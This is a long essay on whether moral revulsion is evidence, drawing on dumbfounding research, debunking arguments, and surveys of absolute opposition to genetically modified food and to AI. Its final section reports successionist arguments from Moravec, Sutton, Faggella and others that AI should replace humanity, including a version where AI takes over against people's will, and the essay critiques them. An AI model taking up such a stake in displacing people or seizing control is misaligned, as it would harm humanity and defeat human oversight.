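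Even if an act is wrong for good reasons, someone's revulsion is evidence that it is wrong only if the revulsion responds to those reasons. A man who refuses every unfamiliar food will be right to refuse a poisonous one, but his refusal is not evidence that it is poisonous. Cullity argues in *Stupid Goodness* that people can respond to moral reasons they cannot state, and considers this ability important in real life, though limited.

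The philosopher Susan Dwyer compares moral judgement to grammar. English speakers accept "What did she say that he bought?" but balk at "What did she hear the rumour that he bought?" Linguists explain the difference by a rule about which parts of a sentence a question word can come from, though hardly any speakers have heard of it. In *Mind Your Morals* (2008), Dwyer writes that she thinks humans have a similar faculty for morality, which develops in children without much explicit teaching and varies from place to place. She sees no reason to expect people to recognise its principles. In *Moral dumbfounding and the linguistic analogy* (2009), she argues that this would explain how people can make moral judgements they cannot justify.

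Dwyer also takes dumbfounding to show that people don't derive their moral judgements from principles they can state. The teaching page *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?* objects that this goes too far. Since people in the original interviews could mostly defend their views on the Heinz dilemma, the interviews suggest only that *some* judgements don't come from known principles.

The grammar comparison has a bigger problem as a defence of revulsion. A sentence that all native speakers accept is good English, because their usage is the only standard, but a whole society can condemn something and be mistaken. Thomas Nagel raised this objection in the 1970s against an earlier version of the comparison by John Rawls. An unconscious rule could explain why people's revulsion follows a pattern without making the revulsion correct.

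### Principles people can state, and one they disown

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested which principles people can put into words. Volunteers on a website rated harmful acts and omissions on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. The scenarios formed 18 pairs, each designed to differ in one respect. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, while Frank pushes the man off with his hands. In both cases, the man's fall slows the boxcar and saves five people. The 332 participants' average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and significantly in 17.

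The researchers then showed people pairs they had judged differently and asked them to explain why. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference that could account for both judgements. The table gives percentages of the 526 explanations the researchers analysed.

| Principle behind the judgements | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
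|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm as a means to a goal is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60% | 4% | 13% |

People could usually state the principle about actions, but seldom the one about means and side effects. They followed the second principle, usually without being able to explain it, yet philosophers have defended it for centuries as the doctrine of double effect. *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser, 2007) found that judgements fitting this doctrine varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion, so they are unlikely to be a local prejudice.

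The results for physical contact are less encouraging for Kass. People could often identify this principle behind their judgments, but they were relatively unwilling to endorse it. Someone who examines her revulsion at cloning could likewise reject the reason behind it.

Later work by Cushman and Young (2011) suggests that two of these patterns, the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect, don't come from a special moral faculty. They found that both distinctions also affect people's nonmoral thinking, and that this helps to explain the moral judgements. People may judge someone who lets a man drown less harshly than someone who pushes him in because they see the first person as less of a *cause* of the death. The experiment can't show whether they should judge this way, because that is a moral question.

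### Disgust at people

Critics of Kass point to occasions when revulsion was wrong. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is at root a fear of contamination by things that remind people of their animal bodies and mortality, such as faeces and corpses. Societies then project qualities such as sliminess, smell and decay onto groups they want to keep at a distance, including Jews, women, homosexuals and members of low castes. Nussbaum contrasts disgust with indignation, which involves a belief that somebody has done wrongful harm. Other people can check whether that belief is true. She would let the law protect people from a stench next door, but not treat disgust alone as a reason to ban what others do in private.

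Interracial marriage is the standard case against trusting revulsion. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. Disapproval isn't always disgust, but opponents of such marriages often spoke of them as pollution. In 1959 the British judge Patrick Devlin defended criminal laws against homosexuality by arguing that society may suppress what ordinary people regard with genuine disgust. Parliament legalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, and the social collapse that people making such arguments had warned of did not follow.

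Reasoning has also led people to wrong moral conclusions. A Virginia judge who upheld Richard and Mildred Loving's conviction for marrying argued that God had placed the races on separate continents. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers gave scientific-sounding reasons for sterilising people they considered unfit, and some of their opponents could offer little except horror in response. Anyone who tells people to ignore their revulsion and follow the arguments needs to show that the available arguments are more reliable than the revulsion.

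Revulsion has failed worst when people felt it towards groups that had little power, that they often hardly knew, and whose exclusion benefited them. This is a strong reason to distrust revulsion at a *kind of person*, but a weaker reason to distrust revulsion at cannibalism.

### The debunking argument

BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes a more general complaint, that policy should rest on reason and not on evolved responses to dangers such as spiders. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have developed arguments of this kind. Singer, writing in 2005, considered why people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others but accept diverting a trolley that will kill one person instead of five. Our ancestors lived with violence at close range for millions of years, so humans may have evolved a strong emotional reaction to it, but nobody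 could kill by throwing a railway switch until recently. Singer thinks that this difference has no moral importance, so we shouldn't trust the reaction. Applied to revulsion, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge an act wrong because some process makes them recoil from it.
2. That process would make them recoil whether or not the act was wrong.
3. They have no other good ground for the judgement.
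4. Therefore, they are not justified in making it.

The conclusion is not that the act is acceptable, since a badly supported judgement can still be true.

The first premise needs evidence about the particular judgement. People who grow up together seldom want each other sexually, which is some evidence in the case of incest. There is much less evidence for cloning, because our ancestors never encountered it. Experiments have found that unrelated disgust has little or no effect on how harshly people judge, so a critic who attributes the verdict on cloning simply to disgust would have to show that disgust at cloning itself drives it.

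The second premise is not entirely true even of incest. If the aversion evolved for the reason given in Paxton, Ungar and Greene's strong argument, it developed in response to a morally important harm and misleads people only in unusual cases. Jacobson's work challenges the third premise, because someone who also objects to the risk or to the betrayal of a family relationship has a reason besides the aversion.

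The most common reply is that the argument discredits too many beliefs. Evolution probably also explains why people think that pain is bad, that parents should care for their children and that cheats deserve punishment. If an evolutionary origin discredits a judgement, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which Singer's utilitarianism depends on. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that debunking arguments aimed at selected intuitions tend to threaten all evaluative beliefs. Singer has answered that some principles, such as impartial concern for everyone's good, are hard to explain as products of natural selection. But natural selection can explain why people care about their own pain, and impartial concern gives them nothing to promote unless they already think some things are good or bad.

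A narrower version of the argument avoids this problem by rejecting only judgements that depend on something the person herself considers irrelevant, rather than every judgement with an evolutionary origin. Cushman and colleagues' participants who disowned the principle about physical contact have a reason to distrust their harsher view of Frank, even without any theory about ancestral violence. As the philosopher Selim Berker objected to Greene and Singer, the argument then rests mostly on a judgement about what is morally relevant and very little on the science.

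Some people would defend their intuitions more directly. In a response to Kass published by Econlib (2009), an ethical intuitionist holds that moral theories should begin with simple, concrete cases. On that view, an unexplained judgement can be a legitimate starting point, because every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. But human cloning is neither simple nor, so far, concrete, so an intuitionist can remain unsure whether to trust her horror at it even if she trusts her horror at murder.

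### Refusing to deliberate

Some philosophers think that weighing certain options can itself be a mistake. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits a husband to save his wife in such situations, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that the first thought was enough. Williams also wrote that a person may find some actions unthinkable and not consider them even as a last resort.

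Tetlock's account of taboos offers a social reason for trusting an unexplained revulsion, since refusing to make a comparison signals commitment. Suppose one business partner works out each morning whether it would pay to cheat you, and another never considers it. Both have been honest so far, but the first will presumably cheat when the gain is large enough. You have good reason to prefer the second, even though she may be unable to explain why she never considers cheating.

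Refusing to hear an argument can also protect people who can't assess it. A recovering gambler who declines to hear about a new betting system is probably wise, even if he couldn't find the flaw in it.

These are reasons for refusing to deliberate, but they don't show that the forbidden option is wrong. A white Virginian in 1958 could have found it unthinkable that his daughter might marry a black man, and his neighbours would have taken his refusal to discuss it as proof of loyalty. If everybody refuses, a community can't discover which of its taboos are mistakes. Williams's example concerns a husband who has to act at once, so it doesn't imply that nobody may ever ask, in a seminar or a legislature, what husbands owe strangers.

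One solution is for most people to refuse to discuss the question while a few examine it on their behalf, as ethics commissions do. This works only if the majority tolerates those few, and Tetlock's hospital experiment suggests that it may not. Refusal is also a poor defence once powerful people support the proposal, because they can go ahead while its opponents decline to talk. Kass thought horror was the fitting response to cloning, but he still argued against it, testifying to a presidential commission and writing at length about his reasons.

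### When revulsion is better evidence

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, proposed in 2009 that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains regular signs of what is going on and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before they can say how they know, and blood tests later show whether they were right.

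No test shows whether a moral judgement is correct, but people can learn from its consequences and from the complaints of those affected. Prejudice and self-interest also matter, because they can produce revulsion at something whether or not it is harmful. Independence matters too, because agreement among a million people is much weaker evidence if they all learned their revulsion from the same source than if they reached the same view separately. The table applies these conditions to five cases.

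| Object of revulsion | Experience of similar cases | Chance to discover a mistake | Prejudice or self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating spoiled meat | Extensive | Good, because illness soon follows | Little |
| Sex between siblings | Some in most societies | Moderate, because families keep it secret | Little |
| Interracial marriage, United States, 1958 | Little for most people | Poor, because segregation kept people apart | Strong |
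| Cloning a human being | None | None until somebody does it | Unclear |
| Replacing humanity with AI | None | None in time for humans to use it | Disputed |

Greene applies a similar test to moral problems. He compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for, and advises people to rely less on intuition when genes, culture and personal experience have not prepared them for a problem. Cloning and the replacement of humanity are unfamiliar problems of this kind. But his advice also applies to people who feel no revulsion at these proposals, since their calm has not proved more reliable.

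A proposal without precedent may still contain familiar parts. If someone suggests that machines should kill everyone and take over the planet, people's horror at the killing rests on long experience, and anyone can give reasons for it. To find out what else repels them, one could change the proposal so that nobody dies early and people choose to have no more children. Someone who is still revolted is reacting to something else, perhaps the end of human life itself. Kass expressed a similarly broad concern in *Preventing a Brave New World*, where he supported a cloning ban partly as a way to control technologies that threaten a "post-human" future. Nobody has a record of how reliable revulsion is in judging changes that large, so revulsion alone should only slightly shift a person's estimate of whether such a proposal is wrong.

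Someone who can't explain her revulsion could still reasonably act on it for now. A hiker who dislikes the look of a snow bridge may turn back without knowing what is wrong with it, because a detour takes an hour and a fall could kill her. When a proposal is irreversible, even weak evidence can justify waiting and looking for reasons. But the case for waiting depends on how much harm would come from wrongly waiting and from wrongly going ahead. A ban on cloning would prevent some infertile couples from having a child, and those couples could fairly ask what the ban's supporters expect to learn in the meantime.

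## Surveys of absolute opposition to technologies, from modified food to AI

Some supporters of a ban on cloning might agree to lift it if the technique proved safe and useful, while others might want to keep it regardless. A short questionnaire distinguishes the two groups by measuring absolute opposition, which people say they would maintain whatever the benefits and even if there were no risk. Psychologists have used it to study opposition to genetically modified food and, more recently, AI.

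### Four statements

Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted the questionnaire from Baron and Spranca's research on protected values. They asked people to agree or disagree with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. In paraphrase, these were:

1. I do not oppose this.
2. The law should prohibit it, however great the benefits and however small the risks.
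3. Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
4. It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine.

Anyone who rejects statement 1 counts as an opponent, and an opponent who accepts statement 2 counts as an absolute opponent. Psychologists call acceptance of statement 2 "consequence insensitivity." Statements 3 and 4 measure quantity insensitivity and universalism, two of the properties that Baron and Spranca linked to refusing to make trade-offs.

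Almost anyone with a moral conviction would agree with statement 4, even if the conviction was carefully reasoned. A person who thinks slavery is wrong thinks it was wrong even in societies that approved of it. Statement 3 is odder, because it doesn't follow from an absolute rule. Someone who thinks murder is always wrong will normally think two murders are worse than one. Yet 80% of participants gave the same answer to statements 2, 3 and 4. Some of these were supporters who rejected all three, but some opponents may have accepted all three just to show they were strongly against genetic engineering.

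None of the statements asks people for a reason.

### Modified food in the United States and Europe

Scott et al. ran their survey in June and July 2013, with a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and income. They excluded inattentive people and those who gave contradictory answers, which left 803. Of these, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of the opponents (71%) opposed it absolutely. Nearly half the sample said that the law should prohibit the technology whatever good it might do.

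Scott et al. doubt that these people had weighed costs against benefits, partly because Americans know so little about the subject. In another 2013 survey, 54% said they knew "very little" or "nothing at all" about biotechnology. People who know little might still have strong convictions because they are following a moral rule, or because they are relying on someone they trust, as most people do about the safety of medicines.

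A pilot study with 355 MTurk workers tested whether arguments for genetic modification would reduce absolute opposition to it. Some participants rated ten arguments, including its potential to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency and to reduce world hunger, before they answered the questionnaire. The others answered the questionnaire first. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who had read the arguments and 35% among those who had not yet read them. This difference could easily be chance, but a study of this size can't rule out a useful effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, the results are compatible with anything from a small rise in opposition to a fall of about 16 points.

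Opposition is more common in Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, report on 1,599 people in nationally representative samples. Among opponents, 93% in France, 87% in Germany and 81% in the United States were consequence-insensitive, meaning that they opposed the technology regardless of its consequences. These opponents were also less willing than others to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. The data are probably older than the article, because shares calculated from the slides of their 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, are almost exactly the same.

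### Disgust, fear and beliefs about harm

To measure disgust, Scott et al. asked participants to imagine people eating modified food, such as tomatoes with added genes that keep them fresh longer. On a scale from 1 to 9, disgust averaged 5.5 among absolute opponents, 4.4 among other opponents and 2.6 among supporters. Disgust distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents, but anger did not. For fishing that kills dolphins, anger distinguished the two groups and disgust did not. Absolute opponents of modified food were also more easily disgusted in general, so Scott et al. suggest that disgust partly causes their opposition.

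In three of the four scenarios, people felt more disgust when the eater did not know that the food was modified. This doesn't fit physical revulsion very well, because the food is the same in both cases. Scott et al. suspect that participants were reacting to deception by the companies selling it. If so, at least some of the "disgust" was disapproval. But when participants had to choose between a disgusted and an angry face, 54% to 59% chose the disgusted one, depending on the scenario.

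In Scott et al.'s own analysis, perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions much better than disgust did, with standardised weights of 0.55 and 0.12. Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data in *No Absolutism Here* and found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions even among absolute opponents, and if anything more strongly than among other opponents. They could not find any pamphlet, book or website that condemned modified food while admitting that it had benefits. In their view, people who claim to ignore consequences are mistaken about themselves.

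The correlation alone does not justify that conclusion. A person who already rejects modified food may come to believe that it causes cancer, as Haidt would expect. People can also think a practice harmful and still oppose it absolutely, since absolute opposition only means refusing to accept the harm in exchange for any benefit. Gray and Schein's figure that harm predicts moral judgement 30 times better than disgust is also inflated. They calculated it by squaring each predictor's weight, which is misleading when the predictors overlap, as risk and disgust do here.

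Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, objected instead to the way Scott et al. measured disgust. They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to react to seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or standing near someone with body odour. In one survey, the students rated how "disgusting" each event was. In another, they rated specific reactions, including nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out". Most students in a follow-up understood "creeped out" as unease about a possible threat. The two surveys were three weeks apart, and their order varied. Three weeks after the later one, the students answered a question based on statement 2 about modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research.

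| Students' reaction to the unpleasant events | Correlation with absolute opposition to modified food |
|---|---|
| Called them "disgusting" | 0.25 |
| Felt creeped out | 0.25 |
| Felt nausea, gagging or loss of appetite | 0.03 |

Royzman and colleagues conclude that the earlier link with disgust arose because people use the word loosely, and that the feeling behind absolute opposition is closer to fear. But a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in opposition. The students' agreement with statements about moral purity predicted their opposition better, with a correlation of 0.35, than any of these feelings did.

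The study measured how squeamish or nervous students were in general, rather than how they felt about modified food. Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, had asked about the food itself. They showed 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people two scenarios and asked which of four faces matched their own. For a modified apple, 23% chose the disgusted face and 19% the fearful one; for modified salmon, 31% and 20% did. Disgust was more common than fear, but about half of the participants or more chose an angry or neutral face. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, replied with new evidence that people mainly feel worry and suspicion about modified food, and estimated the true prevalence of disgust at about zero.

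Inbar and Scott count a general urge to avoid contamination as disgust, while Royzman and colleagues require something like nausea. A finding of suspicion would be more interesting for this report, because a suspicious person usually suspects something specific and might be able to say what it is.

### Whether people understand the question

Gray and Schein ask readers whether the law should prohibit child prostitution no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone will say yes, and will be unable to imagine any benefits. By Scott et al.'s standard, these readers are insensitive to consequences, even though they object because of the harm to the children.

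A later paper, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, reported five studies of how people understand statement 2. Most apparent absolute opponents had misunderstood it, could not give a valid answer to it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not give a valid answer, absolute opposition fell to nearly zero.

What we can conclude from that figure depends on the screening. If people can't imagine modified food being safe, their answers about safe modified food are hard to interpret, but removing them from the sample doesn't show that they would accept it. Royzman and colleagues' study of Julie and Mark raised a similar problem when it excluded everyone who expected harm. The later paper also reports a more convincing result. After the researchers helped opponents imagine a world where modified food was safe and useful,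 most became willing to welcome it in that world.

This result looks inconsistent with the pilot study, in which ten arguments made little difference. But to be persuaded by those arguments, people had to believe claims about real food, perhaps made by companies they distrusted. They could respond to the imagined world without believing any such claims. Many opponents may be willing to accept trade-offs in principle but distrust anyone who tells them the benefits have arrived.

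### Machines that make moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, studied opposition to AI before chatbots were in wide use. Across nine studies, people disliked machines making moral decisions, including life-and-death ones, in driving, law, medicine and war. The dislike persisted even when the decision turned out well, which resembles consequence insensitivity. It was associated with a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling, reduced the dislike somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

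People who believe a judge should be able to understand what a sentence means to a prisoner have a reason to oppose machine judges, even if the machines produce good outcomes. Whether machines can have that understanding is a separate question, and the systems people had in mind in 2018 were much less capable than today's.

Bonnefon et al. (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, review the experiments that followed, including work on machines as moral patients, which people can wrong, and as moral proxies, which act on people's behalf. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, question the assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. People who accept that assumption might drop their objection as AI improves. Those who reject it could admire a system's abilities and still oppose letting it sentence defendants.

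### How many people oppose AI absolutely

The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues applied the questionnaire to AI. Their preprint (a paper made public before peer review), *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, contained two studies in its 2025 versions and contains four in its 2026 version.

Study 1 measured moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024. There were 69,890 headlines, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, a blog post that reprints a summary by the researchers. Moral language was about as common in these headlines as in those about modified food and vaccines, and slightly more common according to the summary. It rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines are weak evidence of what the public thinks. A newspaper reporting a fraud committed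 with AI will probably use moral words because of the fraud, and its readers may have no objection to the technology.

In Studies 2a, 2b and 3, representative samples of Americans answered questions about several uses of AI. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents were consequence-insensitive, and most also accepted the statements about quantity and other countries. The table compares these results with those of the food surveys.

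| Survey | Date of the data | Practice | Opponents, as a share of everyone | Absolute opponents, as a share of opponents | Absolute opponents, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott et al., United States | 2013 | Genetic engineering of plants and animals | 64% | 71% | 46% |
| Scott et al., United States | 2013 | Fishing that kills dolphins | 93% | 77% | 72% |
| Inbar and colleagues, United States | By 2019 | Genetic engineering of plants and animals | 65% | 81% | 53% |
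| Inbar and colleagues, Germany | By 2019 | Same | 83% | 87% | 73% |
| Inbar and colleagues, France | By 2019 | Same | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, United States | By March 2026 | Several uses of AI | 6% to 44% | More than half for most uses | 44% at most |

For every use of AI in these surveys, most Americans were not opposed, and absolute opponents were a minority. The preprint describes outright opponents as "few", which is fair at 6% but not at 44%. The claim that most opponents would not change their minds also needs qualifying. According to the second version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses then surveyed (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI), but not for the fourth, which seems to have been chatbots.

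The main result is easy to misread because the numbers are low. Most opponents of AI may say that nothing would change their view even if only one American in 25 holds that position on a particular use. Such people are probably more common among those who argue about AI in public than in a representative sample.

### One attitude behind many objections

Someone who opposes AI in one field is likely to oppose it in others. The researchers analysed these patterns with structural equation models, which test whether a small number of unmeasured attitudes could produce the observed correlations. A single attitude explained people's answers better than separate attitudes to each use. The researchers interpret it as a general moral sentiment about AI. Because opponents usually gave practical reasons when asked why, the researchers suggest that the sentiment comes first and the reasons follow. The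 summary on Marginal Revolution states more bluntly that "You're watching someone feel" when that person's reasons for opposing AI dissolve one after another.

The model can't show that, because it detects only that people's answers have something in common, not what it is or when they acquired it. People who distrust chatbots, legal software and picture generators all because they think AI companies are dishonest would produce the same pattern. The common attitude may not be specific to AI. In Royzman and colleagues' student sample, answers about modified food, nuclear power and stem cells also fitted a single factor.

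People who move from one practical objection to another may have held all of them from the start. A couple who turn down a house because of the damp, the price and the drive to work may mention the damp first. If the agent offers to fix it, they will bring up the price. Researchers could test whether opponents of AI are like this couple by addressing all their objections at once, as Tetlock did with the organ market.

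The general attitude also leaves much unexplained, because people judge different uses of AI very differently. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans on 100 uses. Each person saw 12 uses and, for each one, ticked whichever of five qualities applied: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average acceptability ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

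Eriksson and colleagues then predicted each use's average rating from how often people ticked each of the five qualities, using a formula they had fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so the other three qualities add information that weighing risks against benefits would miss. Reduced accountability mattered most for uses by organisations, while benefit mattered most for personal uses.

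These results fit with a single general attitude, because the preprint compares people and Eriksson and colleagues compare uses. In the same way, some pupils can do better than others in every school subject even though some subjects are harder for everyone.

The 91.4% figure exaggerates how well the qualities explain people's verdicts, since averaging removes individual disagreements, and people who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each use's qualities by giving equal weight to the people who accepted it and the people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. The two sides largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), agreed fairly well about which were unnatural (0.55), and hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). Perhaps people judge the benefits to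 suit their verdict, or perhaps opponents and supporters honestly disagree about what AI is good for.

"It is unnatural" is the quality closest to an unsupported declaration. Nearly everyone (97%) ticked it for a romantic relationship with an AI robot, but a tick doesn't show whether a respondent could explain what is wrong with unnatural relationships or would only repeat the word. Dishonesty and reduced accountability are easier to defend as reasons, because both describe a way of wronging somebody regardless of the outcome.

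### Acting on the opposition

In Study 4 of the preprint, participants from two of the earlier surveys returned 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation in their earlier moralization scores. If a person with an average score used AI ten times, one who scored higher than about 84% of people would use it roughly six times.

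Because of the long delay, people can't have given moral answers to justify what they had just done in the task. The delay also suggests that the attitude lasts, but it doesn't show that moral conviction caused the avoidance. People who moralized AI in the survey may also have been less used to it or more doubtful about its accuracy, both then and later. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI judged it more acceptable overall (a correlation of 0.22), and experience would also make someone quicker to use it in an experiment.

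The result describes a gradual trend across the whole sample, including people who don't oppose AI at all, so it doesn't show how often absolute opponents refused. An absolute opponent who used AI could still be sincere, because Statement 2 is about what the law should prohibit, and someone can want a law against a practice she finds hard to avoid until everyone stops.

### Absolute opponents who have reasons

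An illustrator objects to AI-generated art because companies trained their systems on her drawings without her permission. If asked in a survey whether the law should prohibit such art no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks, she says yes. She thinks cheap pictures for everyone would not justify taking her work, just as a thief's generosity would not justify taking her car. Her answer classifies her as consequence-insensitive, although she has a clear reason and could easily explain it.

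The illustrator's objection is about rights, and rights are partly a protection against people who point to the benefits of violating them. A defendant who insists on a human judge, or a patient who refuses to let a company use her medical records, could give the same answer. Statement 2 mentions only benefits and risks, so agreeing with it doesn't show that nothing would change a person's mind. The illustrator might change hers if the company asked permission and paid her. To find out, researchers would have to vary consent and payment instead of the benefits.

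Other absolute opponents may have no reason, or one they can't state. The questionnaire puts all of them in one group, so it can't identify people who are morally dumbfounded, though it can identify people whom a list of benefits is unlikely to persuade.

On 10 June, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) presented the findings to general readers in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist whose laboratory she did the research in, introduced the essay. He called AI a "normal technology" and complained that people hold strong opinions about it that they sometimes refuse to examine. On 5 August, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, addressed the reply that an absolute moral objection to AI is perfectly reasonable. According to Inzlicht's introduction, she agrees that it could be, then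 asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and moralization. He adds that her analysis doesn't spare him.

The surveys don't help determine whether a rule against AI art could be reasonable or whether a particular opponent is reasonable, which are separate questions. The first is a matter for moral argument. The second depends on the opponent's reasons and on whether they are true, and the questionnaire records neither. Research on taboo trade-offs may partly explain why critics stay away from the discussion, a puzzle suggested by the title of the June essay. If critics think that weighing the benefits of AI already concedes something, they will avoid a discussion that consists of weighing them, whether their objection is good or bad.

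All the survey data in this section predate the security incidents involving AI agents of July to September 2026, and opposition to AI may have grown since. A new survey with the same four statements would be a good test of whether absolute opponents really disregard risks. People who do so have no reason to become opponents because of an accident, so if the share of absolute opponents rose sharply after the incidents, many of them would have been responding to consequences.

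## How people receive the proposal that AI should replace humanity

Unlike most of the uses of AI in those surveys, successionism concerns a future in which people might be neither alive nor in charge. The view has had serious defenders since the 1980s, although they don't all propose the same thing.

### What successionists propose

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec called the intelligent machines that would replace humanity the children of our minds, and thought people could take pride in them. They would work for humans for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". The comparison makes the end of humanity sound like an ordinary death in old age, but parents who die usually leave other human beings behind, and in Moravec's account there would be none left.

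Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview:

1. Nobody speaks for all of humanity or can decide for everyone how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
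4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

The four steps, if true, predict that AI or augmented humans will succeed humanity whatever anyone wants. Someone could accept that prediction without welcoming it, just as a person can accept that she will die one day without looking forward to it. Sutton would like people to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, though he grants that people could regard the machines as strangers and be horrified.

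Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that it could be good for AI to replace humanity. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is only the current torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? His argument supports only a successor that is conscious, so he has as much reason as anyone to oppose being replaced by a clever machine that feels nothing.

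Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made a related point about fairness when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist". Philosophers use the word for people who discount a being's interests merely because of its species, as racists discount people's interests because of their race. If a machine could suffer and enjoy things, it is hard to see why its interests should matter less because it is made of silicon.

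That is a good reason to treat conscious machines well, but it doesn't justify replacing anyone. A lodger's interests may matter as much as his landlady's, yet he has no claim to her house. A successionist needs a further premise, for example that the world should contain as much happiness as possible, whoever enjoys it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick attacked this premise by imagining a monster that gets far more pleasure from everything than humans do. If the premise were true, humans ought to sacrifice themselves to the monster. Most readers think this conclusion refutes the premise. A successionist can accept the conclusion and say that it looks absurd only because of human self-interest.

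Some people want a successor only in case humans die out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasons speakers give for their opinions about AI risk, finds four speakers who argue that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans die. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They would consider a successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, so it would be misleading to count them as successionists.

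The remaining proposals also differ in what would happen to people:

- **Gradual descent:** people alter themselves or their descendants step by step, until the result is no longer recognisably human. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time.
- **Voluntary handover:** people decide to give AI control of the future and perhaps to have no more children.
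- **Replacement against people's will:** AI takes over, or its makers let it, whether or not everybody else agrees.

The objection to killing applies fully only to the third version. Handover raises the question of who may decide for everyone else, and gradual descent may not count as replacement at all, since nobody says that *Homo erectus* was wronged by having us as descendants. In conversation, people mix these versions. A biologist at the symposium told Vox's reporter that he wanted to merge humans with AI, which sounds like gradual descent, but added that not all humans would make it through.

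Nobody has counted how many people are successionists. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, and Vox's reporter concludes that the view is not a fringe one. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), also lists belief in a worthy successor among the motives of people building advanced AI. But people who attended didn't necessarily agree with the idea, and one of the speakers in New York came to argue against it.

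### How bad people think extinction would be

No published study appears to have described an AI successor to participants and asked what they thought of it, or why. Psychologists have studied what people think of human extinction without a successor, which is a useful starting point.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 436 Americans in two surveys and 143 Chinese people whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In each sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The rest, about a quarter of participants, said neither, so they were indifferent to extinction even with nobody to take over. Vox's reporter may still be right that the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant.

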